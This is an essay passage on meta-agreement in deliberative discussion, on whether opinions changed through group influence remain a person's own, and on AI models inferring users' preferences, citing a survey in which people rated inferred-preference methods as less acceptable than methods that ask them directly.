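One explanation is that discussion leads people to see a choice in the same terms. In an example about energy, participants learn that coal is cheap but dirty, wind is clean but expensive, and gas is in between. They can then disagree about which is best but still rank the options along the same line. List and colleagues call this meta-agreement. The other explanation is that people adopt the rankings of politicians they identify with, which requires less thought.

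The effect was larger among better-informed participants, which fits the first explanation, but people who learn a lot about an issue may also learn where their party stands. Either way, the result concerns options on a single issue. People who come to see energy policy as a trade-off between cost and pollution won't necessarily become easier to predict on immigration.

Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, object that the conditions for meta-agreement are very demanding and leave little room for pluralism. In one of their examples, three policies range from banning religious schools, through allowing private ones, to funding them publicly. This order makes sense to someone who cares about the availability of religious education. But a parent who worries mainly about unsupervised schools might prefer a ban, then public funding, then private schools. Her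 ranking doesn't fit the order because it puts the middle policy last, and she could make it fit only by giving up that worry or letting another consideration outweigh it.

### Whose coherence it is

A person who changes her mind in a discussion can still have a view of her own if she accepts the reasons for the change. People form most of their opinions with the help of others, so outside influence alone doesn't stop a view from being their own. The parent would keep her independence if she came to believe that supervision mattered less than she had thought, but she would lose some of it if she dropped the concern only because nobody else in the group shared it.

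Simon and colleagues found that preferences that had shifted to support a decision moved back within a week or less, so interviews at the end of a weekend may catch people in a temporary state. A partial test would be to interview participants again some months later, ask for their reasons, and see whether they apply the same reasons to a question that nobody had discussed. If they did, the discussion would have produced coherent reasons, not only rankings that fit a line.

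When a model fills in a user's answers, the coherence comes from the model's picture of a group, not from the user changing her mind. She can't reject that picture unless she sees it. A developer could show her the inferred answers and let her correct them before they affect what the model tells her. Participants in PRISM-X seemed to want this kind of control. On a 100-point scale of acceptability, they gave an average of 74 to methods that ask people for their preferences or judgements, and 53 to methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history, demographics or psychological traits.
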